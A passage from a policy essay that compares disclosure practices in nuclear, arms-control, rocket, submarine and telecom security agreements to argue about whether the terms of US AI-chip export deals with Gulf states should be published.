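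Eighteen senators, two of them Republicans, asked the administration in September to release the letters, pointing out that the United States had made dozens of 123 agreements without secret terms (Benari, 2026, *US senators demand Trump release classified Saudi nuclear deal documents*). Representative Brad Sherman, who read the classified part, says it has a blank page labelled "to be filled in later" (Sherman, 2026, *Congressman Brad Sherman Statement on Trump Administration Deal*). He argues that Congress therefore never received the whole agreement, although the law requires it. Sherman opposes the deal, and only people with access to the classified part can check his account.

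The agreement had not taken effect in early December 2026. The Senate rejected an attempt to block it that month, according to Al-Monitor's *Senate rejects bid to block US-Saudi nuclear deal* (2026). The Arab Gulf States Institute's *Congress and the U.S.-Saudi Nuclear Deal* (2026) forecast that it would enter into force later in December. Ninety calendar days from 24 August would have ended on 22 November, but the date was presumably later because some days when Congress is in recess don't count.

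The IAEA's board still has to approve the inspection agreement before any joint nuclear work begins. The White House has also said that the deal will go ahead only if Saudi Arabia joins the Abraham Accords, under which several Arab countries have established relations with Israel, but the public text does not include this condition.

Publication also matters to neighbouring countries. In its 2009 123 agreement, the UAE accepted that the United States could end cooperation if the UAE enriched uranium or reprocessed spent fuel. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Prospects for U.S.-Saudi Nuclear Energy Cooperation* (2026), an accompanying minute promises the UAE terms no less favourable than those of other countries in the Middle East and lets it request talks on an amendment. The UAE can now compare the Saudi text with its own, but chip buyers in the Gulf can't compare their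 terms in this way.

### Part 810 and the undisclosed Saudi authorisations

American companies can export some nuclear know-how without a 123 agreement. Under Part 810 of the Energy Department's regulations, the Secretary of Energy can authorise a company to share reactor designs, training or help with making fuel. The Secretary must find that this is not "inimical to the interest of the United States". The State Department must concur, and the Secretary must consult the Commerce and Defense departments and the Nuclear Regulatory Commission. Congress has no 90-day review. A Part 810 authorisation therefore resembles a chip licence more than a 123 agreement does, because the government gives it to a company and doesn't need a published agreement with the buyer.

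From 2017 to 2019 the department granted seven of these authorisations for Saudi Arabia, so that companies could discuss and market reactors there. The public learned of the first six from press reports in March 2019. The companies had asked the department in writing to withhold them, and officials said the documents contained proprietary information. Until then, the department had usually let people read such authorisations at its headquarters.

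The dates of the Department of Energy's seven authorizations for companies to share nuclear technology with Saudi Arabia became public in June 2019, after Senator Tim Kaine had pressed for them. The department had granted two of the seven after Saudi agents killed the journalist Jamal Khashoggi, who had lived in Kaine's state of Virginia, including one only 16 days after the killing. Publishing the recipient, country and date of each authorization when it was granted would have been enough to start the debate at the time, without disclosing any reactor designs.

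GAO reviewed the wider negotiations at the request of senators from both parties. It reported in 2020 that the two governments had "not made significant progress" because they disagreed about the Additional Protocol and about enrichment and reprocessing. GAO also had trouble establishing how the agencies had managed the talks. A 2008 law requires the President to keep the two foreign affairs committees "fully and currently informed" of such negotiations, but GAO could not tell whether this had happened, and congressional staff said they had learned of some developments from the press. GAO proposed regular briefings.

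Congress's best-known changes from this period concern safeguards rather than the secrecy of Part 810. One restricted Export-Import Bank support for nuclear exports to Saudi Arabia. Another, in a December 2019 defence law, barred the President from submitting a proliferation assessment for certain countries without the Additional Protocol unless he first sent Congress a report justifying the deal. That requirement led to some disclosure. The administration sent its Saudi report in November 2025, and Reuters (2026) obtained a copy and reported the missing guardrails in February, five months before the signing.

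### How inspection treaties divide rules from findings

A 123 agreement depends on inspections, and few of their results are public. The IAEA bases most of its safeguards agreements on a public model from the early 1970s, and each country's own agreement is normally public too. The model's central rule, which Kerr and Nikitin quote, is that safeguards cover material "in all peaceful nuclear activities within the territory of the State".

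The working details are in "subsidiary arrangements", which include an attachment for each facility. The attachments cover matters such as where inspectors take measurements and which records they see, and the IAEA keeps them confidential. The model agreement also bars the IAEA from publishing what it learns from inspections, except for summaries that its board approves and the countries concerned accept.

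Each year the agency publishes its conclusions in a standard form. If a country has the Additional Protocol in force and the agency has finished a broader evaluation, it can conclude that *all* the country's nuclear material stayed in peaceful use. For a country with only the basic agreement, such as Saudi Arabia, it concludes only that the *declared* material did. Readers can see how much the agency is prepared to vouch for, but not the measurements. The agency sends its board a more detailed report, and the board must tell the UN Security Council if it finds that a country has broken its safeguards agreement.

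The Chemical Weapons Convention, in force since 1997, has a published annex on confidentiality. Staff of the OPCW, the organisation that runs the treaty, may see sensitive information only if their work requires it. They sign secrecy agreements that continue for five years after they leave. The Director-General must investigate suspected leaks, and a special commission can settle disputes between the organisation and a member state. The annex also allows the release of general information on how the treaty is working, if the member states have approved it, and of information about a particular country, if that country agrees.

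The OPCW has published useful results under these rules. In July 2023 it announced that it had verified the destruction of all declared chemical weapons, 72,304 tonnes in total. It also reported for years that it could not consider Syria's declaration accurate and complete. ECRA also protects company secrets, but it gives outsiders no regular totals or conclusions.

New START, the last treaty limiting American and Russian long-range nuclear weapons, allowed each country to deploy up to 1,550 warheads under its counting rules. The two countries exchanged detailed data twice a year, notified each other of changes and could each carry out up to 18 inspections a year. The United States published both countries' totals, so anyone could compare them with the limit. In September 2022, Russia had 1,549 deployed warheads and the United States had 1,420. The number of warheads on a particular Russian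 missile stayed confidential, although the United States could publish details of its own forces.

The inspections stopped in March 2020 because of the pandemic and never resumed. Russia suspended its participation in February 2023, and the data exchange then broke down. The treaty expired in February 2026, as Reuters reported that month, but the public had lost the Russian totals three years earlier. A published chip count could be lost in the same way if it depended on both governments continuing to cooperate.

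### The Parchin arrangement

Parchin is a military site near Tehran where the IAEA suspected that Iran had once tested explosives for a nuclear weapon. On 14 July 2015, the day Iran and six world powers concluded their nuclear deal, the agency and Iran signed a "road-map" for resolving questions about Iran's past work. The public road-map mentioned a separate arrangement on Parchin but did not include its text.

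Two Republicans in Congress, Tom Cotton and Mike Pompeo, drew attention to the arrangement after IAEA officials told them in Vienna that it would remain confidential. Few American officials turned out to have read it. Secretary of State John Kerry said he had not. Wendy Sherman, the chief American negotiator, said the agency had shown her documents but the government had no copy. The administration said its experts knew the contents and offered to brief members of Congress in private.

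In August the Associated Press reported that, under a draft it had seen, Iranian staff would take the samples and photographs at Parchin, and the IAEA would check that they were authentic. Inspectors normally take such samples themselves. Critics said Iran would be inspecting itself.

Yukiya Amano, the agency's head, met senators but did not show them the text. He said he was legally bound to keep it confidential, like hundreds of similar arrangements with other countries. He also said that the reports misrepresented the agency's work and that the arrangement met its usual standards. Confidentiality had a practical basis, since countries might show inspectors much less if they expected publication. But it meant that Amano was asking people to trust a procedure that seemed to depart from normal practice, and he could not show them why it was sound.

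The secrecy also created a legal dispute. A law passed that May required the President to send Congress the Iran deal with all its side agreements. The administration replied that it could not send a document it did not have. On 10 September the House voted 245 to 186 that the President had not complied. Senate Democrats blocked a resolution against the deal on the same day, and the deal went ahead. The missing text took up a good part of the debate but did not decide the outcome. Supporters of the deal had no document they could use to answer critics.

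Iranian staff took the samples in September while the IAEA monitored them. In its December report, the agency rejected Iran's explanation that one building had been for storing chemicals, and found that Iran's later construction work had seriously undermined the agency's ability to verify what had happened there. So the arrangement did not stop the agency from reaching an unfavourable conclusion. It is still unknown whether its own inspectors would have found more if they had taken the samples.

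### Public rules and independent inspectors

Outsiders have two good reasons to believe an IAEA finding when they can't see the evidence. They can read most of the rules the inspectors apply, and the inspectors work for neither the seller nor the buyer. Governments fund the agency and sit on its board, so it is subject to political pressure, but no single government can quietly tell it to ignore a breach.

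Under New START, American and Russian officers inspected each other's bases, with no independent inspector. Their inspections could still be credible because each government had a strong reason to object if the other cheated.

| System | Rules the public can read | Who inspects | Regular public results |
|---|---|---|---|
| IAEA safeguards | Model and national agreements | IAEA | Yearly conclusions |
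| Chemical Weapons Convention | Treaty and confidentiality annex | OPCW | Totals and conclusions |
| New START, until 2023 | Treaty, with its limits and procedures | The other party | Totals for both countries |
| Gulf chip agreements | General export rules; the subjects of some terms | BIS | None announced |

The rules of the Gulf chip agreements are only partly public, because the terms that each buyer accepted beyond the general export rules are unpublished. Their inspector, BIS, is independent of the buyers but not of the seller's government. It belongs to the Commerce Department, which announced the Qatar deal as a success and also runs the programme to promote American AI abroad. If BIS reported a serious breach in Doha, it would embarrass its own department, whereas a New START inspector's government had little to lose by exposing the other side. American partners who monitor G42's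 chips through the Common Operating Picture may also have a commercial interest in the deal. The closest thing to an independent inspector in the published chip rules is the laboratory that tests chips bound for China, and its work ends before the chips leave the United States.

An international agency for data centres would take years to set up, if governments wanted one at all. Independent assessors could do some of the work sooner, but publishing the rules doesn't have to wait for either. At Parchin, the most damaging secret concerned who would take the samples, which was a matter of procedure. For a Gulf data centre, the equivalent question is whether BIS reads the usage logs itself or relies on the operator's summary. Commerce could answer that in one sentence without revealing anything about how the site protects its chips.

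## Comparison with agreements that protect other technology

An American rocket at a foreign launch site raises some of the same worries as an American chip in a foreign data centre. Local staff work near the equipment, and the US government wants to stop anyone from copying or keeping it. For rockets, the United States signs a Technology Safeguards Agreement (TSA) with the host government. The agreements with Brazil and Australia are public, and they cover physical security in far more detail than anything the Commerce Department has released about AI exports to the Gulf.

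### Rockets in Brazil and Australia

The Brazilian agreement covers launches from Alcântara, a base near the equator, and took effect in December 2019. Brazil's Senate printed the whole text in its official journal, as Senado Federal's *Acordo entre o Governo da República Federativa do Brasil e o Governo* (2019). Its main security duties are:

- Brazil admits people to "restricted areas", which the two governments designate together, only if the US government has authorised them. Badges with a name and photograph control entry.
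- American officials at the base for a launch may inspect American equipment at any time, without notice if they choose. They may also watch it by closed-circuit television.
- Only staff on the American side may open sealed containers. Brazilian officials may watch, but they may not examine the contents technically, record them or copy them.
- After a launch, the American side dismantles its support equipment and takes it away. If the project ends, it must remove or destroy whatever is left.
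- If a rocket crashes, Brazil returns any debris it finds without studying or photographing it, unless the two governments agree otherwise.
- If Washington concludes that someone may have broken the agreement, it can suspend or revoke the export licence. It must promptly tell Brazil why, and after a revocation Brazil must help to send the equipment back.

These terms cover most of the six elements of a testable term. A photograph of an unauthorised person in a restricted area, or a rocket part in a Brazilian laboratory, would be evidence of a breach. The terms are weakest on how often checks happen, because American officials may inspect at any time but don't have to.

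The details for each launch are in a Technology Transfer Control Plan, which is not part of the published agreement. The American exporter writes the plan in consultation with its Brazilian partner, and both governments approve it before the equipment arrives. If a plan conflicts with the agreement, the agreement prevails. The public can therefore learn the minimum level of protection, but not details such as camera locations.

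Australia signed its space technology agreement with the United States in October 2023. The text became public only when the government put it before parliament four months later, according to *The future of Australia's commercial space sector under the US-Australia space technology*, by the law firm Corrs Chambers Westgarth. The agreement took effect in July 2024.

The two governments also published a side arrangement, the Australian Space Agency's *Arrangement between the Government of Australia and the Government of the United* (2024), which covers access to American equipment by Australian police, coroners, safety inspectors and customs officers. American staff normally accompany these officials, who should use the least intrusive inspection methods. In an emergency, the officials can enter alone.

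The side arrangement has its own secrecy clause. If someone requests photographs of American equipment or information about it, Australian authorities are expected to consult the US government and use any available legal grounds to refuse. The two governments published these rules but agreed to protect the information the rules cover.

A launch site is easier to guard than a data centre, though, because rocket equipment comes for a launch and then leaves or is used up. The comparison is also weak on remote access, as it is with arms sales. The Brazilian text bars unmonitored access "by any technical means", which would include spying on a rocket from a distance. But customers don't rent rockets for remote use, as they do computing power, so neither agreement needs anything like a know-your-customer (KYC) check.

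### Objections in Brazil and Australia

Brazil took almost twenty years to accept a technology safeguards agreement with the United States. It signed a first version in April 2000, but the Brazilian Senate refused to ratify it, citing a loss of sovereignty because Brazilian officials would have only restricted access to American vehicles and equipment, according to SpaceNews. In August 2001, while Congress was examining the agreement, the science ministry sent legislators a booklet to answer their main doubts, *Esclarecimentos sobre o Acordo de Salvaguardas Tecnológicas com os Estados Unidos* (Ministério da Ciência e Tecnologia, 2001).

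The Wilson Center, a Washington research institute, found that the 2019 version met some of the earlier objections. It described the new text as more reciprocal and wrote that Brazil could veto the people whom the US government designates as American participants, which seems to overstate Brazil's power. The text lets Brazil object to a person, and the two governments must then consult, but the clauses on access contain no veto. Brazil also keeps its ordinary immigration controls, so it might be able to refuse somebody a visa.

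Critics still thought Brazil was giving up too much. *Bolsonaro hands over Alcantara space base to Trump, reaffirms submission to US* (2019), from the left-wing news outlet Brasil de Fato, reported that the new version replaced "segregated area" with "restricted area" to deflect criticism about lost autonomy. (The Australian agreement kept "segregated".) Flávio Rocha, a foreign affairs professor, told the outlet that the deal put Brazil's sovereignty at risk and aimed at alignment with Washington "at all costs".

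The outlet later reported that nearly 800 families near the base feared removal if it expanded, and said the agreement provided for this expansion. The agreement's articles on technology, access and launches contain no such clause. The families may well have had good reason to worry about Brazil's own plans for the base, but anyone who reads the agreement can see that those plans are separate from it.

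In Australia, the complaint was more about paperwork. Joel Lisk, a space law researcher at Flinders University, said Australia's agreement with the United States imposes "significant supervision, disclosure and compliance requirements" on the government and on companies that want American business, according to Defence Connect's *Australian launch industry to boom with new US agreement*. He also thought it had advantages over similar US agreements with Britain and New Zealand.

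Brazil's legislators objected to what the 2000 agreement did, and the later version changed some of it. The long delay therefore doesn't make a clear case for secrecy, though a negotiator could argue that legislators might have objected to less if they had not been able to read the text. The agreements were published in both countries because they went through a parliament. No elected legislature in the UAE, Saudi Arabia or Qatar could have blocked the chip deals, so Washington can't expect the buyer's side to force disclosure of the terms.

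### AUKUS and the "Understanding"

AUKUS is a security partnership between Australia, the United Kingdom and the United States. On 5 August 2024 the three governments signed an agreement that allows the other two to supply Australia with reactors for nuclear-powered submarines, along with closely guarded information about how they work. The Australian Submarine Agency published the agreement as *Agreement Among the Government of Australia, the Government of the United Kingdom* (2024), even though it is hard to think of a more sensitive technology to share.

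The agreement's main articles require the recipient to protect what it receives against "theft, espionage, sabotage, unauthorized access, or any other hostile activity". The three governments must review physical security periodically and whenever the supplier thinks it needs strengthening. If one government materially breaches the agreement, each of the others can demand the return or destruction of whatever it supplied.

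A public annex then sets working rules for information, buildings and staff. For example, computer systems that process the reactor information must meet the requirements of the American naval nuclear programme, and a security clearance for other secrets is not enough to access that information. The third layer is a set of information security policies that the governments decide "in writing" but the agreement does not reproduce. Readers can therefore see that Australia's computers must meet an American standard, and who sets it, without learning how the systems work.

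The controversy was about a fourth document, a non-binding "Understanding" that "provides additional related political commitments". President Biden mentioned it in his letter to Congress, printed as the U.S. Government Publishing Office's *An Agreement Among the Government of the United States of America* (2024), when he submitted the agreement on 7 August under section 123, the same law that covers civil nuclear agreements. The three governments did not mention it in their joint statement about the signing, reprinted in Asia Pacific Defence Reporter's *Statement from AUKUS Partners*.

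Two days later, David Shoebridge, the defence spokesman of the Australian Greens, complained that Australians had to "find out from Washington" what their own government was doing. He asked what was so damaging that the government had to keep it secret, and feared that Australia had promised to join the United States in a war with China in return for the submarines.

The Understanding was secret only briefly. The Australian government put the treaty documents before parliament on 12 August, and they included both the agreement and the Understanding, according to WSWS's *AUKUS documents underscore advanced plans for war against China* (2024), from a socialist website that opposes AUKUS. The full text is now public as the Australian Submarine Agency's *Understanding Among the Government of Australia, the Government of the United Kingdom* (2024).

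The Understanding has ten short points. The United States and Britain should not "unreasonably withhold" information, material or equipment from Australia, and should make best efforts to transfer what the parties agree on. But the cooperation must not degrade their own naval reactor programmes or their ability to meet their military needs. A government that wants to leave should give a year's notice. The Understanding contains nothing about China or joining a war.

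The document that prompted Shoebridge's worst suspicion did not support it. WSWS still wrote that the published documents "clearly" did not contain all the political commitments that Biden had mentioned, but it offered no evidence of others, and the ten points fit Biden's description reasonably well. Nobody can prove from a published document that no further one exists, though, and the governments had made one harder to rule out by letting Australians learn of the Understanding from a letter to the US Congress.

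The reasons for the delay are unclear, though the Australian government may have been waiting to publish everything together. According to the treaties committee's report, the Parliament of Australia's *AUKUS treaty*, the government's official analysis cited national security and operational capability as the reasons for not consulting the public before signing. The committee then received 260 submissions, held four public hearings and supported the agreement, which took effect in January 2025.

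Donald Rothwell, a law professor, told the committee that the agreement, which runs to 2075, would need additional instruments over its life. Under the U.S. Code, Congress is supposed to get the text of non-binding AUKUS documents, including side letters and annexes, but, as with the Saudi nuclear side letters, the public may not see them.

### CFIUS and Team Telecom

Rocket and submarine agreements are between governments, but many of the promises in a chip deal come from companies. The United States already collects similar promises from companies in two other settings and treats them differently.

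The Committee on Foreign Investment in the United States (CFIUS), which the Treasury chairs, reviews foreign purchases of American businesses. If a purchase raises a security risk, the committee can ask the companies to sign a mitigation agreement. The agreement might limit who can access certain technology, require a government-approved security officer, or bring in an outside auditor. The law exempts companies' CFIUS filings from release under FOIA, and the agreements normally stay confidential.

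CFIUS publishes a yearly report with aggregate figures. The report for 2023 lists 233 formal notices of transactions and 246 mitigation agreements and similar measures that agencies were monitoring at the end of the year. It also lists typical measures without linking them to companies. Outsiders can learn from it how busy CFIUS is and roughly what it asks for, but not whether a particular company has strict terms or has kept them.

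In August 2024 the Treasury went further and disclosed that CFIUS had fined T-Mobile $60 million for breaking a 2018 agreement connected with its purchase of Sprint. According to the Treasury, T-Mobile had failed to prevent unauthorised access to some sensitive data in 2020 and 2021 and had been slow to report some of the incidents. The company blamed technical problems after the merger. This is more than BIS has published about any Gulf buyer's compliance, even though the CFIUS system is about as secretive as ECRA's. But the Treasury described the breach only in general terms, without the wording of the clause that T-Mobile had broken, and disclosed it three years after the events.

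The second setting is telecommunications. A foreign-owned company that wants to carry international calls or land a cable in the United States needs permission from the Federal Communications Commission (FCC). A group of security agencies known as Team Telecom, led by the Justice Department, reviews the application. If the agencies want safeguards, they negotiate an agreement or a letter of assurances with the company and ask the FCC to make compliance a condition of the licence. They usually file the document in the FCC's public records, so the security conditions on a telecom licence are normally public, unlike those under ECRA.

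China Telecom's American subsidiary signed one of these letters in 2007. It is short, and an outsider can read five main promises in it:

- to make its American customer records available in the United States in response to lawful American requests
- to take "all practicable measures" to prevent unauthorised access to communications and records
- not to give foreign governments access to them without American approval
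- to keep a contact person in the United States
- to tell the agencies about certain changes and applications to the FCC

Not all of these terms are good. "All practicable measures" is nearly as vague as "rigorous", and the letter set up no regular inspections. But when the security agencies asked the FCC in April 2020 to revoke the company's licence, people could compare the accusations with the promises. One accusation was that the company had long had no proper written security policy. China Telecom denied breaking the letter. In October 2021 the FCC found that the company had wilfully broken two of the five provisions, one on protecting records and one on notifying the agencies, and revoked its authority to operate. A federal appeals court upheld the decision in December 2022.

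Some of the evidence was confidential or classified, so outsiders could not check everything, but they could read the promise, most of the accusation, the company's defence and the regulator's reasons. If BIS took away a Gulf buyer's chips today, outsiders might not be able to read any of the equivalents.

Later Team Telecom agreements are more specific. A 2003 agreement with Global Crossing, an operator of undersea cables, let officials visit the company's American network control centre on 30 minutes' notice. When Google and Meta sought permission in 2021 to use the Pacific Light cable between the United States and Asia, they promised to assess the risk to sensitive data every year and to be able to restrict or stop traffic on the cable within 24 hours. Companies generally give detailed security plans and equipment lists to the agencies without putting them in the public file.

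No intruder is known to have used a published Team Telecom agreement to break into a network. Chinese hackers did get into several large American telecom companies in a campaign that became public in 2024, but according to technical accounts, they used stolen passwords and known flaws in equipment. This is fairly weak evidence that publication has done no harm, because a victim often can't reconstruct everything an attacker read beforehand. The content of the agreements strengthens the case. Knowing that officials can arrive within 30 minutes may help a dishonest operator a little, but it doesn't help anyone break in.

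The contrast with CFIUS is useful because many of the same agencies take part in both CFIUS and telecom licence reviews and ask for similar safeguards. Part of the difference in disclosure is commercial, since companies negotiating a purchase have prices and plans to protect, while telecom licences have always been public record. The security content of the promises can't explain the difference, because if revealing that an access rule or audit exists were dangerous in itself, it would also be dangerous in a telecom file.

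### The Huawei Cyber Security Evaluation Centre

Under all the arrangements described so far, the public learns more about what the parties promised than about whether they kept those promises. Britain took the opposite approach with Huawei, whose equipment had been in British phone and broadband networks since the mid-2000s.

In 2010 Huawei opened the Huawei Cyber Security Evaluation Centre in Banbury, England. Huawei owned and funded it, but the centre's analysts held high British security clearances and examined the company's hardware and source code for weaknesses. In 2013 Parliament's Intelligence and Security Committee objected that Huawei was in effect policing itself. The government responded in 2014 by setting up an oversight board chaired by a senior official from GCHQ, the signals intelligence agency. Huawei, government departments and British telecom operators also had seats.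 The board published a report nearly every year from 2015 to 2021.

Each report answered the same question: how confident could the government be that it was managing the risks of using Huawei's equipment?

| Report | Main public conclusion |
|---|---|
| 2015 to 2017 | The centre's work gave assurance that the risks were sufficiently under control |
| 2018 | Only "limited assurance", because of shortcomings in Huawei's engineering |
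| 2019 | Limited assurance; further serious defects and no material progress on those from 2018 |
| 2020 | Limited assurance; more vulnerabilities than before, some of which forced operators to take extraordinary measures |
| 2021 | Limited assurance; some improvement, but persistent problems with software quality |

The board supported these conclusions with enough detail for a software engineer who had never seen Huawei's code to understand what was wrong. In its 2019 report, it explained that the centre could not reliably confirm that the source code it inspected was the code running in British networks, which undermined much of the point of inspecting it. The board also reported that one product contained 70 full copies of four different versions of OpenSSL, a widely used encryption library. Old copies often have known flaws, and a company that keeps so many will struggle to update them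 all.

The reports left out the individual vulnerabilities that would have helped an attacker. The centre disclosed those to Huawei and to the operators that had to fix them.

Because the reports repeated the same wording each year, outsiders could easily see the drop in 2018. A journalist could check whether Huawei had fixed the defects listed in the previous report, which is how the lack of progress in 2019 became news. An operator's shareholder could ask what replacing the equipment would cost. The reports also tempered some of the wilder accusations, because Britain's National Cyber Security Centre did not believe that Chinese state interference had caused the defects. They were evidence of bad engineering, which any hostile hacker might exploit.

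They could not check the findings themselves, so they had to decide how far to trust the centre. The obvious reason for doubt was its dependence on Huawei. The board hired the accountancy firm Ernst & Young to audit the centre's independence from Huawei's headquarters every year, and published the results. The centre's unfavourable conclusions are probably better evidence of its independence, because a centre under Huawei's control would be unlikely to have publicly criticised the company for four years.

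It is harder to show that the reports changed policy. Britain decided in July 2020 to remove Huawei from its 5G networks by the end of 2027, but the immediate reason was new American sanctions, which made Huawei's future chip supply uncertain and its products harder to evaluate. The earlier reports made the decision easier to defend and made it hard for Huawei to argue that its equipment had a clean record.

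Under the British model, readers would learn whether a Gulf data centre's safeguards were working that year, which they can't learn from a TSA or a Team Telecom letter. They would not learn the terms, so if they read that BIS had "limited assurance" about a site in Doha, they still couldn't tell whether the operator had broken them.

The table below compares the arrangements, with the two kinds of company agreement on separate rows because their disclosure rules differ so much.

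| Arrangement | Text public? | Details withheld | Independent check? | Results published? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Technology Safeguards Agreements | Yes, including Australia's side arrangement | Security plans for particular launches | No; American officials inspect | No regular results under the published texts |
| AUKUS naval nuclear agreement | Yes, with a security annex; the Understanding followed within about a week | Separate information security policies | Not for physical security, which the three governments review; the IAEA checks nuclear material | None on physical security |
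| CFIUS mitigation agreements | Normally no | Nearly all the terms | Sometimes an outside auditor | Yearly totals; a few penalties |
| Team Telecom agreements | Usually | Security plans and equipment lists | Sometimes an outside auditor; the FCC decides on revocation | No regular results; public decisions in major cases |
| Huawei evaluation centre | The oversight board's terms of reference | Individual vulnerabilities and source code | Partly; Huawei paid for it, but a British official chaired the board | Yes, in reports from 2015 to 2021 |

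## Reasons for confidentiality and the replies to them

The U.S. Department of Commerce does not explain in its Qatar release or its earlier statement on G42 and Humain why it left out the security terms. No explanation turned up in press coverage of the deals, although officials may have given one in testimony or a private briefing.

Officials have at least discussed related questions. In May 2025 David Sacks, then the White House adviser on AI and cryptocurrency, wrote that the diversion of chips to China was "easily addressed with a security agreement and a 'trust but verify' approach", according to The National (2025). He was defending the Gulf deals by citing an agreement the public can't read. The Star's *US clears Nvidia sales to UAE amid AI diplomacy* (2025) reported that in October a US official discussed the first chip approvals for the UAE with reporters but declined to give the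 exact value of the approvals or of the Emirati investment promised in return.

The scholarship on secret agreements offers better arguments for confidentiality than this. *America Makes AI Chip Diffusion Deal with UAE and KSA*, an essay critical of the deals, concedes that "diplomacy must often be done in private".

### Deeks's defence of secret agreements

Ashley Deeks, a law professor at the University of Virginia who later worked as a lawyer at the National Security Council, thinks secret agreements have an undeservedly bad name. Deeks (2017), in *A (Qualified) Defense of Secret Agreements*, puts the number of legally binding ones that the United States concludes at about a dozen a year, and suspects there are many more non-binding ones. She gives five reasons why governments make them:

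- The agreement contains classified information, and releasing it would defeat the purpose.
- The governments will be frank with each other only if nobody else is listening.
- Publication would embarrass one partner, for example by making it look as if it had surrendered sovereignty.
- The governments expect their own publics to object.
- The agreement may be illegal.

Deeks finds the last two troubling and largely accepts the others. She found that most of the secret American commitments that have become public were consistent with the UN Charter, and that some advanced its aims. She admits that this sample may mislead, since the worst agreements may be the ones that stay secret. Her standard also has little to do with chips, since a deal with weak customer checks would not violate the Charter. Her finding is therefore a good reason not to treat secrecy as a sign of illegality, but it is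 not evidence that the hidden terms are good.

One of her examples is Qatar, which secretly promised its Gulf neighbours in 2013 and 2014 that it would limit its help to groups hostile to them. When Saudi Arabia, the UAE and Bahrain cut ties with Qatar in June 2017, they accused it of breaking those promises. The public could not read the promises until CNN published them about five weeks later.

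Outsiders don't know which of the five reasons, if any, applies to the chip deals. Commerce could name one without revealing any terms. Deeks (2019) notes in *Secret Reason-Giving* that giving reasons in public can improve officials' decisions and deter abuses of authority. In the letter published by the Office of Rep. Kamlager-Dove, some legislators objected that Commerce had upgraded the UAE's export status without "a justification or evidence" that the country had fully cut off cooperation with China on AI and technology.

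### Details that would help attackers

A foreign intelligence service that wants to steal model weights may have years to plan. It can combine small facts that look harmless separately, such as the make of a door lock and the time guards change shift. Even an ordinary rule can help it. If an agreement requires two employees to approve every transfer of weights, the service knows it must recruit two people.

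The usual reply is Kerckhoffs's principle from cryptography, which holds that a system should stay secure even if the enemy knows how it works, so long as the key stays secret. Auguste Kerckhoffs included it in a list of requirements for military ciphers that he published in 1883. Too many people know a cipher machine's design for it to stay secret for long, and replacing every machine is expensive. A key is short, few people need it, and an army can change it overnight.

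Kerckhoffs's principle applies only partly to data centres. Builders, guards, engineers and suppliers all learn how a data centre works, so an operator that relies on their silence is already vulnerable. But fences and guards mostly delay an intruder until somebody notices, whereas a good cipher with a secret key can be practically unbreakable. Hiding the guards' rota therefore adds real protection, and the principle is no reason to publish it.

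One argument for publishing requirements and standards is that a site was never very safe if it becomes unsafe when people learn which standard it must meet. The table separates requirements and standards from details that an attacker could use.

| Subject | Requirements and standards | Details that would help an attacker |
|---|---|---|
| Physical access | Who clears staff and visitors; how long the operator keeps entry logs | Floor plans, camera positions, guard rotas |
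| Networks | The cybersecurity standard; which systems the operator must keep apart | Network layouts, equipment versions, unrepaired flaws |
| Remote access | Which customers the operator must refuse; the limit on computing power for others | Alarm settings and the patterns that analysts look for |
| Chip location | The permitted sites; how often inspectors count the chips | Dates of surprise inspections; how tracking software resists tampering |

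G42 has already made some of its security measures public. Semafor's *G42 leans on security in US chip talks* (2025) reports that the company bars Chinese nationals from working at its data centres, buys hardware only from Western countries, and keeps its computing systems physically separate from the cameras and cooling, so that an attacker can't reach the servers through a weakness in the other equipment. It also names the encryption standard, FIPS 140-2, which lets outsiders ask whether G42 has upgraded to the successor that the US government approved in 2019, FIPS 140-3. None of this includes site-specific details such as floor plans. If G42 thought it safe to tell a news site, Commerce would have trouble arguing that the equivalent licence conditions are too dangerous to publish.

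The case for secrecy is stronger for detection methods. The political scientists Carnegie and Carson, in *Secrets in Global Governance*, use the term "adaptation costs" for the harm a government suffers when others change their behaviour after learning what it knows. Publishing an intercepted call may expose a violation, but the callers will stop using that phone. After the United States published its photographs of Soviet missiles in Cuba, an internal CIA memo complained that "the Soviets will know exactly what mistakes to avoid in the future".

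G42 watches for changes in computing load that might mean a customer is training a large model, according to Semafor. If G42 published the load that triggers its alarm, a customer could spread the work out to stay just below it. The same objection could be made to publishing a legal limit, but operators can't obey a limit they don't know, which is why the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) published the 12,000,000 TPP limit in its November rule.

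### Terms that buyers would refuse in public

Some Gulf governments might accept American inspectors privately but not want their citizens or neighbours to read about it, which is Deeks's third reason for confidentiality. The UAE has a history of such worries. It saw the Cloud Act of 2018 as eroding its control over its own data, and Semafor traces G42's secure systems partly to that law. The act, an American law, can oblige companies such as Microsoft to hand over customer data in a criminal investigation, even when the data is abroad. A Gulf state that trades with Beijing may also be willing to turn Chinese customers away but not to sign a public promise to do so.

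If Washington insists on publishing a security term, such as a ban on Chinese customers, the buyer might refuse it. Washington would be better off with an unpublished ban than with no ban.

Buyers' own behaviour weakens this argument, at least for the UAE. The UAE Embassy advertises that G42's pilot tracking system will give American partners a live view of its chips. It also advertises an American customs post in Abu Dhabi where US officers carry out inspections and enforce US law on travellers, which is a plain concession of sovereignty. Australia has also published its AUKUS agreement on submarine reactors. Brazil's Congress never approved the first rocket-safeguards agreement with Washington, but Brazil later accepted and published a revised one.

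A government can boast more easily about a voluntary pilot than about a duty that another government imposed on it. Qatar and Saudi Arabia may also be more sensitive about disclosure than the UAE. A reasonable test would be whether the buyer has asked for confidentiality, and for which clause. An objection to naming China could justify withholding the clause that names it, or rewording that clause to cover every country under an American arms embargo, but it would not justify withholding how often BIS inspects.

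A buyer can also have a stronger reason than pride for wanting confidentiality. In *Why Arms Control Is So Rare*, Coe and Vaynman (2019) ask why states keep paying for arms races when an agreement would leave both sides better off. They find it incomplete to say that each side fears the other will cheat, because a state could prove its compliance by letting inspectors in. However, inspectors would also see things unrelated to compliance.

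In their model, one state might secretly arm and another monitors it. The first state will not cheat in secret if:

**δ[λ + τ(1 − λ)]S ≥ δλ(W − V) − k**

Here τ is the chance that monitoring detects an attempt to arm that has not yet succeeded, and λ is the chance that an attempt succeeds in one period. S is the value the deal saves the two sides compared with its collapse. W is what the cheater gets if it succeeds in arming, V is what it gets if the deal collapses, and k is the cost of trying. δ is the discount factor applied to the next period.

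The left side is what a cheater can expect to lose, since the other state withdraws its rewards once it detects the attempt or sees the finished weapon. The right side is the expected gain. A larger gain therefore requires better monitoring, which sets a minimum for τ.

There is also a maximum level of openness that an agreement can allow. As inspectors see more, the monitoring state learns more that would help it in an attack or an arms race. Above the maximum, it would gain more from using that information than from keeping the deal, and the inspected state, knowing this, refuses to open up that far. If the minimum openness an agreement needs is higher than this maximum, no agreement is possible, however much both sides would gain from one.

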